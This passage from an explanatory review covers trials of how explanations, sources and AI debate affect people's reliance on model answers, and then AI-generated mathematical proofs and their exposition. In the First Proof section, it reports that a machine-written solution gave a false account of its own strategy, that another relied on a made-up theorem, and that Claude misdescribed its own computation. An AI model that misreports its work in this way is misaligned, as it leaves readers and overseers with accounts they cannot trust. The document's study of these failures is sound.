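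Participants did respond to wording such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that always matches the two. In those trials, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now old. The method also works only if the model's internal confidence is reliable.

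Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what happens when an answer comes with links to sources. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with a model's help, and half of the model's answers were wrong. The last column here is calculated from the other two:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
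|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% |

As in the trial by Palod and colleagues, explanations led people to accept wrong answers more often but lowered false trust. Sources alone led people to accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

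The sources were real and mostly accurate, so invented citations might have had a different effect. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When people opened one, they took about twice as long and answered correctly 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they did not. They chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful readers were more likely to open links.

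People were also less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions, accepting 69.7% of these compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations, although noticing the contradictions took no specialist knowledge. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may have contributed to the difference in acceptance.

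### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that an explanation is useful for such decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but a reader can check an explanation that gives them as 83 and 97 with one multiplication. For an estimate of the calories in a photographed meal, however, an explanation that lists the calories in each ingredient leaves the reader with several guesses to check instead of one.

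Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice that depends on its costs and benefits. In a simplified version of their argument, checking an answer is worthwhile if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking exposes the error, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of checking. In the trial by Palod and colleagues, half the answers were wrong and a correct judgement earned 25 cents, so even a perfect check was worth only 12.5 cents. With one wrong answer in ten, it would be worth 2.5 cents. People who do not check may therefore be making a reasonable decision.

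Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation, because following it took much less effort than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to check or correct answers paid more. An explanation therefore helps when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem and the benefit of a correct answer justifies that effort.

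This may be why Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit on one task and none on another. Participants answered ten LSAT questions with advice that was right 60% of the time:

| Advice on LSAT questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice replaced by the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
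| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that saw model-written explanations did better than the 60% they would have scored by always following the advice. On visual puzzles, explanations did not improve accuracy over showing the answer alone, and people who read a model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of the model's errors. A verbal account of a visual pattern is probably harder to check than an argument about a short passage, which a reader can compare with the passage itself.

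Each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from wrong advice. One of these may be a mistake, so the improvement in recovery needs to be tested in another trial.

Developers can make checking easier by putting the evidence next to the claim it supports. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), a study of AI fact-checking, people consistently used the evidence to check the system's verdicts. They looked at it less often when they also had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that discusses this work, reports that people followed wrong advice no more often with explanations built around extracts from the evidence than with no explanation. Reasoning traces are much harder to check.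 In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users described them as long, repetitive and badly structured, and some turned to web searches instead.

### Debate before human judges

Another way to make checking easier is to have a second model look for flaws. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Unlike an explanation that gives arguments on both sides, a debate lets each model answer the other. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser model that argues for one answer and is wrong about half the time.

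Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants were sceptical of mainstream science on COVID-19. All the models were versions of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and participants could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between models, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with a single adviser. Among sceptics it was only 4.7 points higher, which was not statistically significant.

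When people started with the right answer and an adviser argued against it, only 49.3% still gave the right answer at the end. Debate made such reversals less common among people with mainstream views, but each session took about 11 minutes.

A later trial used stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (*p* = 0.028), and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a single adviser.

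Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against the adviser. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, in which case the difference in final accuracy, about 9 points, would have a standard error of nearly 8. The debate group also started below chance and finished about one and a half standard errors above chance. Debate clearly moved people towards the truth in this trial, but there is only weak evidence that it left them more accurate than an adviser would have.

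Among model judges given no instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant. Model judges are therefore an unreliable guide to what helps people, as they were in the prediction trials.

People can also easily outscore an adviser who is wrong half the time. In practice, a model usually argues for its own best answer, and a person who knows little can do well by accepting it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared people's scores with the score they would get by always accepting the model's answer. GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who could talk to it scored 69%, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%. The arguments may have helped, but people who saw them still did no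 better than if they had always accepted GPT-3.5's answer.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban, and let them do research online. Half also received research questions written by GPT-4, but these brought no overall benefit. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Giving people access to outside evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that they will really check an answer, since they may look for support for what they already believe.

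### Designing an acceptance trial

The share of wrong answers can decide which explanation wins. In the results of Palod and colleagues, the one-sided group accepted 6.3 more of every 100 right answers than the two-sided group, and 11.1 more of every 100 wrong ones. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong, one-sided explanations produce more correct judgements when

6.3 × (1 − *e*) > 11.1 × *e*

which is true whenever *e* is below 36%. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about 5%. This calculation assumes that people's acceptance rates stay the same when errors become rarer. They may not, because people have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

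A good trial would follow these steps:

1. Choose readers who can follow the explanation but can't verify the answer without it. For each problem, ask beforehand whether they could solve it, and analyse those cases separately.
2. Use the model's own errors and the explanations it would really give for them. An adviser with orders to defend a wrong answer may be more or less convincing than a model that is honestly mistaken.
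3. Include a group that sees only the answer, and compare every group with the score from accepting everything.
4. Pay people for correct judgements, with a larger penalty for the kind of mistake that would do more harm in practice.
5. Run one version with half the answers wrong, which gives the most precise comparison of the two acceptance rates. Run another with a realistic error rate to find out whether people become less careful.
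6. Report the acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, along with the time people took. False trust alone can improve while people accept more wrong answers.
7. Recruit enough people. Detecting a 10-point difference in wrong acceptances takes about 400 judgements of wrong answers per group, or 100 people who each judge four. At an error rate of 10%, collecting those 400 takes 4,000 judgements per group.

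## A worked case: AI proofs that people must come to understand

In an acceptance trial, people judge an answer from its explanation. In mathematics, a computer can check the proof instead, once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean. The explanation then only has to teach people why the result is right, not convince them that it is. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that computers checked before any person understood them.

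### What a checker settles

When Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, he posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he thought it inappropriate to post a mass of unreadable prose, and said his own attempt had passed 250,000 pages. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure, so the figure is only a rough guide to the length.

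Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which tests each step against basic logical axioms. A bug in the kernel could let a wrong proof through. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to appear in more than one version. The day after the announcement, the Mathlib Initiative, named after Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and separate checkers had validated the proof.

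The formal statement must match the original because a computer checks only the theorem that someone has typed in. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, warn that a formal translation can be provable and still differ in meaning from the original problem. The risk of a mistranslation was small for the Riemann hypothesis because many experts know the statement. It would be larger for a theorem about objects that nobody had defined in Lean before. Passing the kernel's check also doesn't show that a result is new or important.

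The certificate doesn't show which idea makes the proof work. Alpöge's note gives an outline, which starts from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on *multiplicity*, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats. If every solution to some problem is a root of that polynomial ten times over, the problem has at most ten solutions.

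Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that finding repeated roots takes calculus, and that this technique does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaces the missing multiplicity with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out that the chain's length has to be roughly the square root of the size of the sum over primes that the argument bounds.

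Lean did not check this outline. Alpöge acknowledged in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument. He had taken his account of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". A certified proof can therefore come with a wrong explanation. Claude also compiled a timeline of the discovery, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. Checking the timeline would require the records of the work, because the proof does not show how Claude and Alpöge found it.

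People may be able to understand the argument even though the code is so long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude also turned the known proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days, and specialists had understood that proof for decades. Much of the Riemann code is probably routine too, and Holtz's short but still incomplete derivation suggests that a readable argument exists.

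### A counterexample that people soon digested

The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. Such a map is locally invertible if no two nearby points land in the same place. The conjecture was that a map that is locally invertible everywhere never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are. The test for local invertibility is whether the map's Jacobian determinant, a formula built from its rates of change, is a nonzero constant.

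On 20 July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which came out of work with the model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it independently with another proof assistant, Isabelle. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
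- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

where *u* = 1 + *xy*. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by substitution. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, the last coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The mathematician Terence Tao worked through the example on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Tao writes that the check is extremely quick but makes the map look like a "massive miracle". The determinant could have had terms up to degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients had to be zero at once. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have at most 360 to adjust.

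Tao's explanation replaces most of this coincidence with an idea about multiplying polynomials:

1. Multiply a linear polynomial *L* = *as* + *bt* by a quadratic one, *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*². The result is a cubic. Someone who sees only the cubic (*s* − *t*)(*s* − 2*t*)(*s* − 3*t*) can't tell which of the three factors was *L*, so the multiplication is not invertible.
2. It can still be locally invertible. If *L* and *Q* have no root in common, a small change to both moves the roots only slightly, and it stays clear which root belongs to *L*.
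3. Doubling *L* and halving *Q* leaves the cubic unchanged, which would spoil this. Tao therefore requires a quantity called the resultant, *a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c*, to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when *L* and *Q* share a root, so the same condition keeps their roots apart.
4. The remaining pairs form a four-dimensional space. To get down to three dimensions, Tao keeps only the pairs for which the coefficient of *s*²*t* in the cubic, *ad* + *bc*, equals 1.
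5. This slice has to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. If *a* is not zero, the two equations determine *d* and *e* from the other three numbers. If *a* is zero, they reduce to *bc* = 1 and *b*²*c* = 1, which force *b* = *c* = 1 and leave *d* and *e* free. Further algebra shows that the two parts fit together smoothly.

Tao says there is no completely satisfactory geometric reason yet for why the last step works, but the reader is left with only one surprise instead of more than a thousand unexplained cancellations. Tao also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, so machines helped with the explanation as well as the discovery.

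### Turning machine output into an argument

People can also start from the formal proof. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof resolving number 728 in a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. A mathematician named Sothanaphan then rewrote it as an ordinary argument, as Moradifam (2026) recounts in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*. This is similar to a translator model rewriting a solver's answer, except that a computer has already checked every step of the original. Lean has not checked the rewritten version, but a reader who doubts one of its steps can look for the corresponding step in the code.

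Even a short piece of machine output can take people days to understand. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, describes a search for large hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of squares and cubes, in a network of all the orderings of *n* objects. Two orderings are connected if swapping one pair of objects turns one into the other. Overnight, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that did much better than anything the researchers had found, but they did not know why it worked and needed several days to turn it into a construction that people could follow. The dimension of the resulting hypercubes grows like *n* log *n*, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

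### Five stages, and a queue before each

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, asks what mathematicians want from problem solving and begins with the simplest goal, solving as many open problems as possible. Pursuing that goal alone produces many wrong proofs, so someone has to verify them. Verified proofs may be unintelligible, so someone has to write them up. A readable proof does little for the field until other mathematicians accept and use it, and it lasts only if they work it into the standard theory. Tao expects AI to produce a backlog at every stage after the first:

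| Stage | What it provides | Expected backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A proof | None |
| Verification | Confidence that the proof is correct | Proofs arrive faster than people can verify them |
| Exposition | An account that others can follow | Verified proofs arrive faster than readable write-ups |
| Acceptance | Colleagues who have digested the result and use it | Even correct, well-written proofs overwhelm volunteer referees |
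| Absorption | A place in textbooks, with the right proof instead of the first one | Published proofs are too numerous to work into a definitive form |

Some of these backlogs already exist. The website that collects Erdős's problems has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert has vouched for many of them. In several cases, the submitters said they were not qualified to check the proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with results from an internal model. A mathematician writing in Nautilus says that OpenAI has already retracted some of them because of mistakes, and that people can't understand most of the rest.

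Acceptance is slow even without a backlog. The Clay Mathematics Institute will pay $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only after the proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic and said that understanding the proof would take time.

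Tao argues that the goals of mathematics used to advance together. People who solved a hard problem usually developed a technique, taught it to students and gave others something to build on, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of overall progress. An AI system can solve the problem without doing the rest. Williamson makes a similar point about proof, which mathematicians have long used as a proxy for understanding. They had begun to get proofs without understanding before the current AI systems. For example, the computer-generated proof of one problem about Pythagorean triples takes up 200 terabytes.

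### Two complaints about machine exposition

Tao finds that AI-written proofs dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new idea, sometimes obscuring it. They also often don't relate the result to earlier work or give an overview that would help readers decide whether to keep reading.

The best evidence for this comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems with no published solutions. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten problems to four systems in May and June 2026. At least two experts refereed each of the 39 solutions without being told which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

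The reports repeatedly described solutions that treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. One solution justified a step with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". Another covered easy material at length, then dealt with the most important step in a single vague paragraph that relied on standard arguments, which were not sufficient. A third relied on a theorem that the system had made up and that was essentially the result to be proved.

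The referees of a solution about computability found the mathematics correct but doubted the solution's account of its own strategy. One of them called a high-level description in the middle "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The proof didn't depend on that passage, but someone who read only the overview, as busy mathematicians often do, would have misunderstood the strategy. Claude's account of its own addition had the reverse fault, since it was right about arithmetic but wrong about the computation Claude had performed.

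The referees commented on exposition but did not grade it separately. Abouzaid and colleagues told them that a correct and comprehensible solution had to be rated at least "minor revisions", however badly written. One solution to a problem about lattices received the top rating even though one referee called it "not well written" and another said it had lost the "conceptual underpinnings" of the human proof. But referees thought the exposition of one solution was perhaps slightly better than that of a typical human one.

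The instructions may also have contributed. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro specified a complete and rigorous proof with careful lemmas, but included no request for the main idea or for help in understanding it. Models told to teach might have written differently.

In October 2026, referees of the third batch scored exposition separately from correctness and citation. *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark* (First Proof, 2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, answered nine of the ten problems correctly, but that a third of its solutions had a negative average score for exposition. ProofCouncil had solved two fewer problems in the second batch, but without earlier exposition scores we can't tell whether its exposition also improved.

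Tao's other complaint is that a proof can be too polished. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of the difficult parts, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, which show readers where to slow down. A machine can make every step look equally easy, so the text is "easy to read and hard to learn from". By contrast, Tao describes struggling in frustration with a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain as a young mathematician, and eventually learning from it how Bourgain thought.

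Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, took a similar view of a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that became public on the same day as Alpöge's. The draft was about 900 pages long and written without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Masullo admitted it had many imperfections but called them evidence that a human had worked through it.

Nobody seems to have tested whether signs of difficulty help readers learn. Tao's experience is weak evidence, because people who gave up on Bourgain's papers would report a different one. A trial could give readers the same proof with and without such signs. If Tao is right, readers of the polished version may rate it as clearer but do worse on new problems. Apologetic remarks added to a machine's text would have to mark steps that really were difficult. A model could find these in the record of its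 failed attempts, though the steps it failed on may not be the ones that people find hard.

### Does a proof need someone who can explain it?

Tao holds that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He thinks authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford University, called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof without fully understanding it. The mathematician in Nautilus argues that a result loses its value if people don't understand it, because they can't apply mathematics unless they know why it works.

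This last argument is too strong, because people can apply a theorem if they know what it states. Mathematicians had proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and a correct proof immediately turned these into theorems, whether or not anyone understood the proof. Moradifam cites two older precedents, the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians use both without expecting any one person to hold the whole proof in mind, and Moradifam thinks they may come to treat some machine proofs the same way.

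Alpöge acted on a similar view when he released the code before understanding it, though he intends to understand the argument and "to write it properly". James Maynard of the University of Oxford was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

The value of a bare proof depends partly on whether its conclusion is surprising. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they prized the problem largely for what a proof would teach them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March 2026 interview in which Tao said he expected a proof to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct proof that people understood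 would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Mathematicians can't learn any of this from a checker's confirmation that a proof is correct. The Jacobian counterexample, by contrast, was important news even before anyone could explain it, because it showed that the conjecture was false.

Publishing early also has an advantage, since others could start studying the proof before Alpöge understood it. But if the person who first produces a proof gets nearly all the credit, others have little reason to spend months explaining it. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give more credit for exposition, refereeing and absorption, and less for being first. Releasing unexplained code would then do less harm, because colleagues would treat it as unfinished work.

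Machines may eventually do much of the explaining too. Tao expects them to become much better at exposition if their general abilities keep growing, but does not believe that journals can do without human referees. Moradifam describes AI as an unusually patient tutor, which can always offer another example or a simpler starting point, and suggests that it might one day conduct oral examinations. Neither predicts that machines will explain research better than people do. The rapid gains in correctness make that outcome conceivable, but nobody can score whether a mathematician has understood an explanation the way a proof checker can score millions of attempts during training.

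### What would count as learning from a machine's proof

Some institutions have started asking authors for evidence that they understand their work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says the program committee requires this because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

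A video is harder to fake than a paper, but an author could still read out a script a model had written. The video also covers only material the author has had time to prepare. Moradifam raises the same problem with students, whose polished written analyses may reflect the machine's ability instead of their own, and recommends oral examinations with follow-up questions. The most revealing questions would be about cases the proof does not cover.

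One such question about the Jacobian counterexample is whether the construction would still work if Tao had fixed the coefficient of *s*³ in the cubic instead of the coefficient of *s*²*t*. Someone who had only memorised the map could not tell, but someone who had followed the explanation could work out that the coefficient of *s*³ is *ac*. If *ac* equals 1, *a* can never be zero, so the slice lacks the part with *a* = 0 and is not equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

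First Proof has much of the material for a proper learning trial because it publishes human and machine solutions to the same problems. Researchers could choose a problem with a correct solution of each kind and randomly assign graduate students in the field to three groups. One group would read the human proof, another would read the machine's, and the third would spend the same time working from the problem alone. All three would then try new variations of the problem without help. The learning gain from each proof would be the difference between its readers' scores and those of the third group.

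The contributors also described in advance what was new in their own proofs, and these statements could help test whether readers had found the main idea. For a problem in probability, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov wrote that the main novelty was a connection to a well-known conjecture about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil's solution proved several cases correctly, including some that appear to be new, but never mentioned that connection. A reader could check every line of it and still miss what the contributors considered most important. But the statements would not work as an answer key for every machine proof. ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the referees, so readers of that solution should learn a different main idea from the one in the contributors' statement.

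Few research problems have enough suitable readers for such a trial, so researchers would have to combine results from several problems. For the Riemann proof, they may have to rely on what specialists later do with the method. If a mathematician used chains of theta lifts to prove something Claude had not, and could predict where the method would fail, that would be good evidence that the mathematician had learned it.
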